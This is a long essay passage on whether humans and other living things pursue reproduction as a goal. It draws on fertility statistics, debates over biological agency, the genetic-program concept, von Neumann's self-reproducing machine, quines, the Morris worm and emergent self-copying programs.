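Biologists who agree with all this may still find it convenient to write about evolution's plans or a gene's strategies. In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith warned that such language is hard to give up. He borrowed Richard Francis's phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the habit of finding a reason or a plot behind every evolutionary outcome. Veit cites psychological evidence that people fall into this way of thinking easily. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults an animation of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a box, and viewers described the shapes as having goals and intentions.

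Godfrey-Smith also thought that such language distorts the theory. If evolution is the work of an agent pursuing a goal over thousands of generations, the agent must last that long, at least through copies of itself, which makes genes look like the obvious candidates. But selection can work without exact copying, so evolution doesn't need a long-lasting agent.

Dennett called the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" a "brilliant propaganda stroke". He complained that he had expected Godfrey-Smith to give embarrassing examples of biologists misled by talk of agents, but had found none. Given his view of as-if goals, he also didn't mind that such talk mixes the metaphorical with the literal. He was willing to treat even evolutionary processes as agents if it helped people think about them.

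Veit tries to supply the missing examples. The best one comes from experiments on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In a beaker of broth, some mutants produce a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where they get more oxygen. Mutants that live in the mat without making glue then appear. Biologists call them "cheats", and as they multiply, the mat falls apart. The biologists Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that cheats might still be useful because they can leave a failing mat and could start new ones, as seeds do. In a later experiment, groups whose life cycle included cheats became fitter than groups from which the researchers removed them.

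Veit thinks the word "cheat" made this possibility harder to see, because cheating sounds like a problem to solve. He also describes a cheating strain of another bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*, that could not make viable spores on its own. It later mutated into a type that could, and this new type outcompeted the others. The biologist Corina Tarnita recommends neutral words such as "producers" and "non-producers".

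These examples show that the word "cheat" can mislead, but not that it delayed the discovery. Rainey and Kerr used it in the title of their paper, *Cheats as first propagules*. Dennett could fairly reply that they had found a better story about the same agents.

Veit also worries that biologists who look for an agent will start to believe that the goal must have one true owner. Dawkins sometimes wrote as if genes were the only real beneficiaries of evolution, though selection can also act on organisms and groups. Veit adds that treating something as an agent tends to work once biologists have correctly identified what selection is acting on, but by then it may do little more than summarize what they already know.

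### Agency as a research concept

Some biologists go further than Dennett and treat agency as a real property of every organism, including bacteria and plants. In 2022 Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh proposed that agency could fill gaps in gene-centred explanations of how organisms develop and how new traits arise. On their account, an organism has agency because it helps maintain itself by adjusting its structure and activity to its conditions.

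DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, reply that this adds nothing useful. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness: adaptation, which natural selection explains, and the pursuit of represented goals, which requires a complex nervous system. They see no third kind that yeast, ferns and people all share. The claim that a wound heals because healing is the organism's goal doesn't predict when healing will fail, and no experimenter can remove the goal to see what happens. Researchers learn more by tracing the signals that control inflammation and cell growth. Nagel's marks of a goal don't help either, they argue, because death would also qualify as a goal.

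The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, thinks this is mistaken about what agency is. He agrees that some supporters of agency have made excessive claims, but he regards it as something for biologists to explain, not as an alternative to mechanisms or selection. Photosynthesis is real even though chemists can describe it as a series of reactions, and a hare's ability to choose an escape route may be real in the same way. Selection explains why hares flee from foxes, but not why a particular hare turned left, which depends on the ground, how tired the hare is and how close the fox is.

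Ball is persuasive about the hare but less so when he extends the comparison to a phage "pursuing" a bacterium. Phages can't swim and generally reach bacteria by drifting into them. The language of agents suggests a chase that isn't happening, which is the kind of mistake Godfrey-Smith warned about.

Sultan has also rejected the criticism. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), she says that agency, as she uses the word, results from physical processes and does not imply conscious desire or intention, and that its existence is a testable hypothesis. Okasha suspects that the word often means no more than an organism's ability to respond differently to different conditions, which biologists have always recognised. Quanta Magazine also reports that no theory of agency can yet guide a research programme. Henry Potter, who is working on such a theory, thinks progress will come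 from developing measures of agency's different dimensions. Until someone develops them, DiFrisco and Gawne's complaint about the lack of testable predictions remains a strong one.

Bourrat and Barron take a more limited position. Their test is whether an entity could maintain itself and reproduce if someone moved it to a random place within its normal environment. Most organisms could, at least for a time, so they are candidates for having goals. A human gene could not, because a cell copies it only when it is in the right position among other DNA. This counts against the gene having a goal of its own, but passing the test does not prove that an organism has one. Bourrat and Barron leave open whether an organism represents anything, and they recommend describing it in terms of goals only where this helps explain what it does.

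None of these writers' arguments requires natural selection to have a goal. Ball describes evolution as a process without apparent purpose that produces organisms with purposes. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that people can set themselves goals that have no direct connection with fitness, such as winning a game. Selection helped produce the brains that make this possible, but it did not need to have those goals itself.

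## What human childbearing shows

People may in effect be trying to reproduce, or they may be pursuing other ends. Both views fit a past in which sex usually led to children, but they make different predictions about modern societies, where contraception allows sex without conception, status depends on long education and paid work, and nearly every child survives.

If people are trying to leave as many descendants as possible, or merely behave as if they were, they should have more children when they are wealthier and safer, because they can raise more. They should limit their families only where having fewer children now means more grandchildren or great-grandchildren later. If they instead want things that used to lead to children, they should keep pursuing those things even where these no longer lead to children, and have fewer children there. If their goal is to stay alive, they should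 have children mainly for protection or support in old age, and should rarely risk their own health to have one.

Two other views predict less. If adaptations benefit genes, childless people might be compensating for having no children by helping their relatives have more. If selection has no goals to pass on to people, we can't infer from it what they want, though inherited traits that lead to more children should still become more common.

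### Births per woman in 2026

Without migration, a population usually needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. The figure is above two because some children die young and slightly more boys than girls are born. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world average at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. The economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think humanity is now probably below replacement for the first time, and that most of the fall has come in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women.

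Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports estimates that the world fertility rate in 2026 is at most 2.19 children per woman, and that replacement is about 2.20 after allowing for differences in mortality and sex ratios between countries. That gap is too small to be sure of, but some countries are far below replacement. In 2025 the rate was 1.51 in Mexico, 1.35 in Iran, 1.01 in Colombia and 0.87 in Thailand. At Thailand's rate, a hundred couples would have 87 children and fewer than 40 grandchildren.

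Fertility rates this low also make it implausible that childless people are compensating by helping their relatives have more children. By Hamilton's rule, a woman who gives up two children has to help her sister have four extra to make up for it. Where women average about one child each, those extra nieces and nephews don't exist.

Birth rates began to fall long before the pill existed. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) dates the start of the decline to between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe and North America, and to the start of the nineteenth century in France. Couples then relied mainly on withdrawal, abstinence and late marriage, which meant giving up some of the sex they presumably wanted. One of the hypotheses that *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares is that people want sex, and modern contraception has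 separated sex from reproduction. That doesn't explain the early decline, so these couples must have had other reasons for keeping their families small.

### Birth spacing among the !Kung

Among foragers, family size may come closer to the number that leaves the most descendants. When anthropologists studied the !Kung of the Kalahari in the 1960s and 1970s, women typically gave birth about every four years. They gathered food on long walks and carried any child too young to keep up. A woman with a shorter gap between births would often have had to carry two small children as well as the food.

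The anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones tested this explanation in 1986, using birth histories that the demographer Nancy Howell had collected. He found that more children died when the gaps between births were short, and that a gap of about four years left a woman with the most surviving children. For example, suppose a woman has twenty fertile years, enough for ten children two years apart or five children four years apart. If 40 per cent of the closely spaced children survived and 85 per cent of the others, she would raise 4 children with the short gaps and 4.25 with the long ones.

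This evidence is weaker than that from the great tit experiments because it is only observational. A child's death can also cause a short gap between births, since a mother who stops nursing tends to conceive again sooner. Still, the !Kung results are roughly what a biologist would predict by assuming that women were trying to have as many surviving children as possible.

!Kung women could space their births without trying to. Frequent breastfeeding suppresses ovulation, and a woman who is short of food is less likely to conceive. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* adds that !Kung mothers carry their children for longer where there are many predators, which postpones the next conception. A mother who does this is protecting the child she has, and need not intend the delay.

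Kaplan and colleagues think that mechanisms like these kept fertility close to the optimum as long as nearly all wealth was food. Foragers who got more food could raise more children, and their bodies adjusted fertility to the food supply without any plan for a large family. Land, cattle and money broke the link between wealth and fertility, because the body has no mechanism for raising fertility in response to savings.

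The drawbacks of a large family also depend on wealth. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, followed three generations of Finnish families in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Among the landless, each additional birth added less to a woman's number of grandchildren, because a smaller share of her children survived to adulthood. Landowning women did not face the same diminishing returns. So if people were trying to leave descendants, those in rich modern countries should have very large families.

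### The men of Albuquerque

A father in a rich country can expect almost all his children to survive. He might still have more grandchildren by having only a few children, if this made each of them more likely to have a family later. In 1995 the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested this in Albuquerque, New Mexico, where they had interviewed 7,107 men briefly and 1,325 at greater length between 1990 and 1993.

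Kaplan and Lancaster (2003), in *An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis of Human Fertility*, report that the men with the most children (more than twelve) had the most grandchildren, although the most common number of children was two. If having a small family led to more grandchildren, men with a moderate number of children should have had the most. People from large families earned less as adults, but they did not have fewer children themselves.

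Kaplan argues that people inherited a readiness to invest in skills and status, their own and their children's, because among foragers this led to more surviving descendants. Modern economies reward education heavily, so parents spend more on each child and have fewer. In 1991 focus groups, many Albuquerque men said the money and time a child needs were the main limit on their family size. Several Hispanic men from large families remembered when it was acceptable for children to share a bedroom, but said each child now needs a room. Having a room hardly affects whether a child will survive or have children, but it matters to a father who wants his child to live as well as other children do.

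People also invest in their own education, which delays marriage and the first birth. Among American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, high school dropouts had an average of 2.77 children, and those with graduate degrees had 1.43.

### Four generations in Sweden

Tyler had said that contraception can help couples invest more in fewer children. Parents can pass on money and education, so the benefit to fitness might appear only after several generations. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, using Swedish registers to follow nearly all of them and their descendants up to 2009.

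Growing up in a small family brought advantages. People from families of one or two children had better school marks than people from families of seven or more, by about a third of a standard deviation. They were also more likely to go to university, and they earned more. The benefits were greatest in families that were already well off, and smaller benefits were still visible two generations later.

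Members of the cohort had 1.7 children on average, and those who had more children also had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren. The relationship was nearly linear and did not level off, even for the largest families.

Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's long-term fitness. For every living descendant, they multiplied the number of further children that descendant could expect to have by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, then added up the results. A grandchild who could expect two more children, for example, would add 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. The correlation between this estimate and the person's number of children was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match.

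The Swedish parents' choices therefore fit the aim of having successful children much better than the aim of having many descendants. But the evidence comes from one part of one country, where a strong welfare state may have protected large families from the worst hardships. Bolund et al. (2017) contrast the result with other research in which the number of children seems a less reliable guide to long-term fitness. Small families might also prove an advantage in later generations, perhaps in a famine that only the rich survive, but the advantage would have to be large enough to make up for having had fewer descendants in every generation until then.

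### Wanted and unwanted childlessness

A low birth rate does not show that people don't want children. Pravda.Ru's *India's population to hit 1.7 billion before peaking in 40 years* reports a United Nations survey in India in which about 85 per cent of childless people aged 35 to 39 said they would like to become parents. When the Pew Research Center surveyed childless people aged 50 or over in the United States in 2024, 38 per cent said they had wanted children at some time and 32 per cent said they never had, while most of the rest were unsure. But 57 per cent of younger Americans who did not expect to have children said that simply not wanting any was a major reason.

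Kaplan and colleagues think many educated couples end up with fewer children than they wanted because they wait too long. They first want to finish their training and find a partner who will stay, and by then the woman's fertility has declined. These people sometimes regret the delay deeply, but when they were younger they put other things first.

The strength of the wish for children is still important evidence against the view that people's only goal is to stay alive. More than ten million children have been born through in vitro fertilisation since 1978. The treatment is uncomfortable, often expensive and frequently unsuccessful, and nobody undergoes it to improve their own chance of survival.

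However, people who want children usually want only a few. Women aged 18 to 39 in the Indian survey gave an average ideal of 2.1 children. *What do men want* finds that men and women in developing countries usually agree about the ideal family size, and that where they differ, men more often want the larger family. Some evolutionary researchers see this difference as a sign that men and women have separate strategies for maximising fitness. But even if everyone had their ideal number of children, most would have far fewer than the Albuquerque men with the most grandchildren. Infertility and delay can explain why people have fewer children than they want, but not why they want so few.

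### Why so few men donate sperm

Men can have more descendants with little effort by donating sperm. A child conceived with donated sperm inherits half of the donor's genes, just as a biological child he raises does. British rules allow up to ten families to use one man's sperm. If each had one child, he would have ten more children after some months of clinic visits, and other people would bring them up. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible should be willing to pay to donate, but British clinics compensate donors for their trouble.

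Few men become sperm donors. In 2023, Allan Pacey and colleagues reported on the 11,712 men who applied to the sperm bank Cryos in Denmark and the United States during 2018 and 2019, a tiny fraction of those who could have applied. Fewer than 4 per cent of the applicants completed the process and had their sperm released for use. More than half dropped out, and the bank turned many others away, often for health reasons or because their sperm did not freeze well.

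Sperm banks are too new for selection to have given men an appetite for visiting them, which explains why men don't feel drawn to a clinic as they may feel drawn to a lover. But their novelty doesn't explain why a man who already wanted descendants would ignore a new way to get them, since a represented goal should let him recognise an unfamiliar means to it. Men do have reasons to refuse, since a child may trace the donor at eighteen, and a man may dislike the thought of having children he will never know. But these concerns about relationships and responsibility would not deter someone who cared only about the number of his descendants.

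A few men behave very differently. In 2023 a court in The Hague ordered a Dutch man to stop donating sperm after he had fathered at least 550 children. If anyone acts as though he is maximising his fitness, this man did. But his lawyer said he wanted to help people who could not otherwise have children, and we cannot tell from the number of children whether that was true.

### Population growth and the children of richer men

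Population growth does not by itself show that people are trying to reproduce, since recent growth came mainly from fewer people dying young. According to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*, the population grew from 2.49 billion in 1950 to about 8.3 billion in 2026, as life expectancy rose from 46 to 74 years. Over much of the same period, the average number of births per woman fell, from 5.3 in 1963 to about 2.2. A couple who have four children and raise all of them add more adults to the population than a couple who have six and lose three.

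The growth does show how well human desires used to work as proxies for fitness. People who wanted food, sex and living children populated most of the habitable world. But the growth is likely to end. Qazinform reports that Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect the world's population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, whereas the United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084.

The relation between income and number of children gives mixed support to the same side. In most preindustrial societies with good records, rich or powerful men had more children than others. This pattern has not entirely disappeared. In the 1994 American General Social Survey, men with high incomes reported more biological children than men with low incomes. Among the people born in Uppsala, men from higher-status homes had more children, mainly because fewer of them were childless. In Albuquerque,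 however, men who earned more did not have more children.

A wealthy man may attract a partner more easily, so he is less likely to remain childless. That would happen whether he wanted descendants, a wife or merely a good salary. His behavior after the first child or two is more informative, and rich men seldom use their wealth to raise ten or twelve children. Kaplan and Lancaster mention evidence that high-status men in modern societies have more sexual encounters but not more children. Contraception has weakened the connection between having sex and having children.

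Cognitive ability shows a similar pattern. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compares brothers using their test scores from military conscription, which controls for many differences between families. Men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.58 fewer children than men with average scores, and those in the highest had only 0.14 more. Low ability seems to make it harder to have a family. But if men used their intelligence mainly to leave descendants, the most able should have had a much larger advantage.

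### Selection on fertility today

Selection continues despite contraception, as long as people differ in how many children they have and the difference is partly genetic. Goodman and colleagues cite consistent evidence that selection favours an earlier first birth in both sexes, in traditional and modern populations. *Researchers find genetic link between number of children and grandchildren produced* (Yirka, 2014) describes a study of twins born between 1915 and 1929. Identical twins share all their genes and other twins about half, so researchers can estimate genetic influence from how much more alike the identical pairs are. In this study, the genes associated with having more children were also associated with having more grandchildren.

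In 2023 Iain Mathieson and colleagues compared about 785,000 people of European ancestry and found 43 regions of the genome associated with childlessness or the number of children. Some of these regions affect the body, such as the timing of puberty or sex hormones, and others may affect behaviour, such as when people start a family.

Modern conditions probably weaken selection on the body's ability to conceive. *Current global status of male reproductive health* suggests that small families and assisted conception may keep genes for poor fertility in the population. A couple who want two children can have them even if they conceive slowly. But the same conditions may strengthen selection on wanting children, because whether people have children now depends more on their decisions.

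This could eventually make the popular description more accurate. Suppose 1 per cent of couples have three surviving children, the rest have two, and children marry within their own group and have as many children as their parents had. The larger families would be in the majority after twelve generations, or more than three centuries. Real change would be much slower, because children resemble their parents only loosely in family size and customs can change within a lifetime.

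Present-day selection is nevertheless evidence against the claim that people already act as if they were maximising fitness. If inherited traits are spreading because the people who carry them have more children, the population has what Grafen calls scope for selection, so its members cannot all have the best available phenotype.

### Which views the evidence can separate

These findings make it very unlikely that most people's overriding goal is to maximise their number of descendants, or that most people in modern conditions behave as though it were. They also rule out survival as the only thing people want. They do not refute Tyler's reply that childless people act on mistaken "expectations", because that reply is compatible with people having any number of children.

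We also can't tell from birth rates whether people inherit a desire for children as such. Kaplan and Lancaster say that nobody had tested the suggestion that selection gave people a desire for sex but not for children. People might want children because they inherited that desire, because babies arouse their tenderness, or because they grew up among people who expected them to become parents. Before reliable contraception, people with any of these motives would usually have had large families. Kaplan and Lancaster propose measuring how much different people value children, status and sexual pleasure, and testing whether the differences are partly genetic. They also suggest studying whether looking after babies as a child makes a person more likely to want their own.

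Counting children can't show whether genes have a goal or selection works without one, because both views predict the same number of births. If a gene that makes people want children becomes common, one biologist may say that the gene is pursuing its own ends, and another that people with the gene simply had more children.

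## In what sense a living thing is a program

We also can't tell from birth rates whether a human being is a program. Biologists have written about programs since 1961, but by "program" they usually mean the genome, which is only part of each cell, rather than the whole person.

### From 1961 to *The Logic of Life*

Two papers introduced the idea in the same year without mentioning each other. One was the paper in which Mayr explained why his warbler flew south. He compared an animal to a computer that responds appropriately to various inputs, and called the DNA of a fertilised egg "the program for the behavior computer of this individual". The computer in this comparison is the nervous system, which the DNA helps to build, so a person is more like the computer than the program.

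The other paper was by François Jacob and Jacques Monod, molecular biologists in Paris who studied how the bacterium *E. coli* digests lactose. The bacterium makes the necessary proteins in large amounts only when lactose is present and glucose is not, because some stretches of its DNA control the activity of others. Jacob and Monod concluded that the genome contains blueprints for proteins and also a "co-ordinated program of protein synthesis". Peluffo (2015), in *The "Genetic Program"*, points out that neither paper contains the phrase "genetic program". Peluffo also discusses a suggestion that Jacob and Monod were not thinking of computers, since the French word *programme* can mean a schedule, like the sequence of steps for launching a rocket.

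The popular description of a human being is closer to Jacob's 1970 book *The Logic of Life*. The philosopher Jacques Derrida lectured on the book in 1975 and 1976, and quotes its main passages in *Life Death* (Derrida, 2020). Jacob says that a living being carries out a plan that no mind conceived and strives towards a goal that no will chose. That goal is to prepare an identical program for the next generation, or simply "to reproduce". People often credit Jacob with saying that the dream of every cell is to become two cells. In the book, he asks what destiny a bacterium, an amoeba or a fern can "dream of" other than forming two bacteria, two amoebas or several more ferns.

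Jacob supports this with a thought experiment. On an uninhabited world, systems might form that could breathe, grow and react to stimuli but not reproduce. Each would take a long time to form, and a local disaster could end it for good. A system that could reproduce, even badly, would spread. He concludes that in such a system, reproduction is the cause of existence and "also becomes its purpose".

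The thought experiment explains why the organisms around us had ancestors that reproduced. This makes reproduction a selection criterion, but a further argument is needed to show that it is anything's purpose. A mule exists because a horse and a donkey reproduced, yet it can live for decades without reproducing. In a passage that Peluffo quotes, Jacob calls reproduction a goal for each organism but says that the history of organisms has no goal.

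Monod rarely wrote about programs and preferred the word "project". In *Chance and Necessity*, also from 1970, he held that every living thing has one. He defined the essential project as passing on the information that keeps a species the same from one generation to the next, and admitted that he had chosen this definition arbitrarily. The definition let him classify an eye as purposive if it contributes to the project, but it did not show what animals are trying to do.

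### Mayr's programs with endpoints

Mayr later used programs to explain what it is for a biological process to have a goal. On his account, as Okasha sets it out, a goal-directed process is guided by a program that evolved by natural selection, and the program encodes the endpoint at which the process stops. A salmon's homing, for example, has its native stream as its goal. The program exists before the salmon sets out, so the cause of the journey comes before it and is not the arrival. The salmon can have this goal even if the stream has dried up, a case that was difficult for Nagel's account.

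Mayr distinguished closed programs, which are entirely inherited, from open ones, which experience can modify. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother. It inherits the readiness to follow but learns from experience what to follow. Mayr thought most complex animal behaviour came from open programs.

Nagel found the idea of an open program obscure. He also objected that a knee jerk seems to have no goal, though it is as programmed as anything in the body. His main complaint was that nobody can see the program, so we must be judging goals by some other means. Okasha rejects this last argument because how we recognise a goal may differ from what makes something a goal.

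Another difficulty, which matters more for reproduction, is that a program can reliably lead to an endpoint without encoding it. The clock-and-compass program of a young migrating bird contains headings and durations but no destination. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, argue that an embryo develops in a similar way. The genome contains no direct description of the finished animal, and it has too little information to specify the number, position and type of every cell. If a woman's genome does not encode even her own adult body as an endpoint, it is hard to see how it could encode her grandchildren.

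Okasha thinks something like Mayr's account might survive if goal-directed processes depend on inner states that represent their endpoints. This version works well for a person fetching a glass of water. Extending it to development would require showing that a tadpole's genome represents a frog, and biologists and philosophers disagree about whether genes represent anything.

### Genes, eggs and the word "reproduction"

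Okasha calls the program view "at best a metaphor", partly because genes respond so much to their surroundings. In many turtles, for instance, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes a male or a female. This responsiveness counts against Mayr's claim that the program initiates the process, but it is a weaker objection to the comparison with computers, because computer programs respond to inputs too. A more important difference is that most computer programs carry out explicit steps and give the same output for the same input. Mitchell and Cheney point out that gene activity fluctuates at random, and that genetically identical animals develop differently even in carefully matched conditions.

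A second objection is that the genome can't do anything without a cell to read it, and offspring inherit that cell too. An egg already contains proteins that act on its DNA, and the packaging of its chromosomes makes some genes accessible and others not. The historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller suggested that one could equally well call the cell the program and the DNA its data. Mitchell and Cheney reply that the mother's genome directed the making of those proteins. It did, but only inside a cell that had come from her own mother.

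Jacob was aware of this circle. *Remarks on François Jacob's Concept of Integron* (Rheinberger, 2023) quotes him as saying that only the products of the genetic message can interpret it, so reproduction is a cycle in which no part comes first. Rheinberger uses the passage to defend Jacob against critics who thought he had reduced organisms to physics and chemistry.

Derrida complained instead that Jacob based his whole account on the idea of reproduction without ever examining it. Rheinberger finds that Jacob used the word more or less interchangeably for the copying of DNA, the assembly of proteins, the division of bacteria and the sexual reproduction of larger organisms. Only some of these produce copies. Jacob himself notes that a protein does not come from an identical protein, and that sex combines two programs instead of copying one.

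The aim of preparing "an identical program" fits bacteria, which Jacob studied for years, but no human parent passes on an identical genome. In the published English translation of Jacob's book, the aim is "to reproduce". The translators of Derrida's lectures chose "to reproduce itself" because the French verb is reflexive and Derrida wanted to question the "self" in it.

A later objection concerns Jacob's statement that "The programme does not learn from experience." He meant that events in an organism's life do not rewrite its DNA to suit its needs, though selection may do something similar over many generations. Vitale, in *Reading the Programme*, argues that epigenetics has overturned Jacob's claim. Stress or a shortage of food can change the chemical marks that affect which genes are active, and offspring sometimes inherit these marks. But Vitale also quotes the writer Richard Francis,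 who says that such direct inheritance is uncommon in mammals. These exceptions are not yet a reason to abandon Jacob's rule.

### What defenders keep

Jacob's later version of the idea was modest. In a 1979 television interview, which Peluffo quotes, he said that human chromosomes contain instructions for making the right molecules at the right times and places, but that biologists had no idea what language the instructions were in. In his view, the program ensures that a man and a woman have a human child and not a baby elephant. It sets limits on the child's size, but Jacob did not want to say that it determined mental qualities. He thought asking how much of a person's intellect was inborn was like asking how much of Romeo's love for Juliet was inborn. In this version, the genetic program does not contain a decision about whether to have children.

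Mitchell and Cheney propose that the genome is a *generative model*, a compressed set of information from which a system can produce new examples of a certain kind. They want this to replace altogether the idea that the genome is a set of instructions. A blueprint has parts that match the parts of the building, but the genome has no separate part for each part of the body. A recipe is a better comparison, because the cook relies on the chemistry of baking without writing it down, but the comparison is too vague to turn into mathematics.

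They compare evolution and development to a type of neural network called a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses pictures, of horses for example, into a small set of numbers, and its decoder turns these numbers back into pictures. Training adjusts both so that the output resembles the input. Because the numbers can't hold every detail, they come to capture what horses have in common, and the decoder can then use them to make pictures of horses that never existed. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the genome holds the compressed information and the growing embryo is the decoder. Unlike the network's decoder, the embryo has to build itself as it decodes, since each new type of cell reads the same DNA differently.

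The analogy helps explain why thousands of genes can each have a tiny effect on height, and why breeders can still change one trait without changing all the others. It is not yet a worked-out theory, and Mitchell and Cheney list the "data format" of the model among their unanswered questions. They keep the older idea's claim that the genome carries information for making an organism of a certain kind. Their account does not require the genome to contain a goal, and a network that generates horses does not need to represent how many horses there will be.

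### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The comparison with a program is more exact for copying than for development. In a 1948 lecture, five years before the discovery of DNA's structure, the mathematician John von Neumann described how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Giving the first machine a complete set of plans for its own parts is not enough, because the new machine will need plans too. If the plans included a picture of themselves, that picture would have to include a smaller one, and so on for ever.

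Von Neumann's machine avoids this by using its plans in two ways. It has a builder, which can read a description of any machine and make that machine from a supply of parts. It also has a copier, which duplicates a description mark by mark without interpreting it, and a controller that operates the other two. Suppose an engineer writes a description of these three parts on a tape and puts the tape in the machine. The machine then works as follows:

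1. The builder reads the tape and makes a new builder, copier and controller. The new machine has no tape yet, because the tape does not describe itself.
2. The copier duplicates the tape without reading it as instructions.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and sets it going.

The new machine has everything the first one had, so it can do the same. Von Neumann added that the tape could also describe an extra device with some other use, and every later machine would then have that device. A random change to the description of the builder would usually prevent further copying, but a change to the description of the extra device could pass to all later machines. Von Neumann compared this second kind of change to a mutation.

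Cells use DNA in much the same two ways. They read it as instructions when they make RNA from a gene and use the RNA to assemble a protein. They copy it without interpreting it when enzymes called DNA polymerases match each letter with its partner. These enzymes copy broken genes as faithfully as working ones, and they also copy the roughly 98 per cent of the human genome that does not code for proteins. Other proteins act as the controller by timing the copying and the division of the cell.

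The builder in von Neumann's scheme fits living things less well. A bacterium grows and splits rather than assembling a second bacterium beside itself, so each daughter starts with some of the old machinery. Human parents produce a single cell that has to develop. But the scheme shows that something can be a description even if it does nothing without a machine to read it, which partly answers the objection about the inherited cell.

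In a precise sense, then, a cell contains a program for its own reproduction. The program describes far more than the copying machinery. In human beings, it includes much of what it takes to grow a brain. The brain resembles von Neumann's extra device, except that what the brain does can affect whether the DNA is passed on.

### A quine, a worm and a chess program

Computer programs get copied in different ways, and only some of them contain the instructions for it. Programmers use the word *quine* for a program that prints its own source code without looking it up in a file. An English equivalent would be this pair of sentences:

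Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Anyone who follows the instruction will write out both sentences exactly. This is von Neumann's trick, because the reader obeys the first sentence but only copies the second.

A quine's code fully specifies the copying, and copying is all it does. But an ordinary quine hardly has copying as a behavioural goal. If someone deletes a character, it will usually print the wrong thing or fail to run, and it won't switch to another method. Some programmers have written quines that still print the original text after losing any single character. These have a little of the persistence that Nagel looked for, though their output is still only text until somebody runs it.

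A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another without anyone choosing to copy it. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released one that, by most estimates, infected several thousand computers. It exploited flaws in programs for handling mail and looking up users, and it guessed passwords. If one method failed, it tried another. It kept a list of computers and recorded which ones it had infected. It checked for other copies on the same machine, but Morris had set one copy in seven to keep running regardless, and the accumulating copies made many computers almost unusably slow.

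Like the quine, the worm specified its own copying, but it also needed flaws in other people's software. Getting into another computer was clearly a behavioural goal, since the worm tried several ways of doing it. It was arguably also a represented goal in a minimal way, because the entries in the list stood for infected machines and affected what the worm did next. Of the three programs, the worm comes closest to the popular description of a human being.

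Stockfish, a free chess program, has many more copies than the Morris worm ever had. Millions of people have installed it, directly or as part of other software. But the instructions for copying it are in operating systems and download sites, and people use them because they want a strong chess program. Stockfish searches for good moves, and its search takes no account of how many copies of it exist. It will not choose a weaker move to make a game more exciting and attract users. If users came to prefer programs that lose gracefully to beginners, those programs would spread instead, but copying would not be their goal either.

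### A bacterium, a human cell and a human mind

Like the worm, a bacterium carries most of the instructions for copying itself. In *E. coli*, a protein called DnaA opens the double helix at the point where copying starts, and another protein later forms a ring that pinches the cell in two. If radiation damages the DNA, the bacterium makes a protein that blocks the ring until the cell has repaired the damage. It can also grow and divide on many different foods. This plasticity and persistence are enough for a biologist to call division one of the bacterium's behavioural goals. Nobody has found a state in the bacterium that represents two bacteria, so Jacob's "dream" is best taken as an as-if goal.

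Most types of human cell also contain the genes for copying their DNA and dividing, but they use them very differently. Most nerve cells never divide after they form. Mature red blood cells have lost their DNA. A skin cell generally needs chemical signals from its surroundings before it will divide, and it may self-destruct if its DNA is badly damaged. A cell's genome specifies how it copies itself, but the rest of the body strongly influences whether it does. Cancer cells, which keep dividing when other cells would stop, are the human cells that behave most as if copying were their goal.

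The instructions for copying a human being are outside the mind, in DNA. People had children for hundreds of thousands of years without knowing that they had DNA, and someone who does know can't copy it by thinking. The cells that become eggs and sperm contain the machinery for that. The mind affects whether copying takes place, through sexual desire, love and decisions about contraception. Similarly, Stockfish's moves affect how many people install it, although it searches only for good chess moves.

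Installing Stockfish copies the program that chooses the moves, but having a child does not copy the parent's mind, so the likeness has limits. A daughter does not inherit her mother's memories, or her mother's decision at twenty about how many children to have. Jacob regarded the brain as a second kind of memory, alongside the genome, that can pass on what a person has learned. Parents hand down languages, skills and opinions this way, but so do teachers and friends who have no children. A mind can also adopt copying as a goal, as the woman at the fertility clinic has in wanting a child, whereas Stockfish can't decide to care how many copies of it there are.

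### Replicators that nobody wrote

The worm copied itself because Morris wrote it to. In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reported experiments in which self-copying programs appeared without anyone writing them. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of random data, each 64 bytes long. The computer could run any string as a program, but only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. Some instructions moved along the string or repeated a step, and two copied a single byte from one place to another.

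The computer repeatedly picked two strings at random, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program and separated them again. While it ran, a program could overwrite any part of the joined string, including its own instructions. The researchers did not score the strings or reward copying. At first, most of the strings did almost nothing. But in about 40 per cent of runs, within 16,000 rounds, a string arose that copied itself over whichever string it was joined to. Its copies did the same, and its descendants soon filled most of the memory.

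Self-copying programs sometimes appeared even when the researchers turned off random mutation, because the existing programs were already altering themselves and one another. The result depended on the language the researchers chose. None appeared in another very simple language, although self-copying programs are possible in it. The researchers had therefore supplied conditions in which copying could start, including instructions that copied single bytes, but they had not set copying whole programs as a goal.

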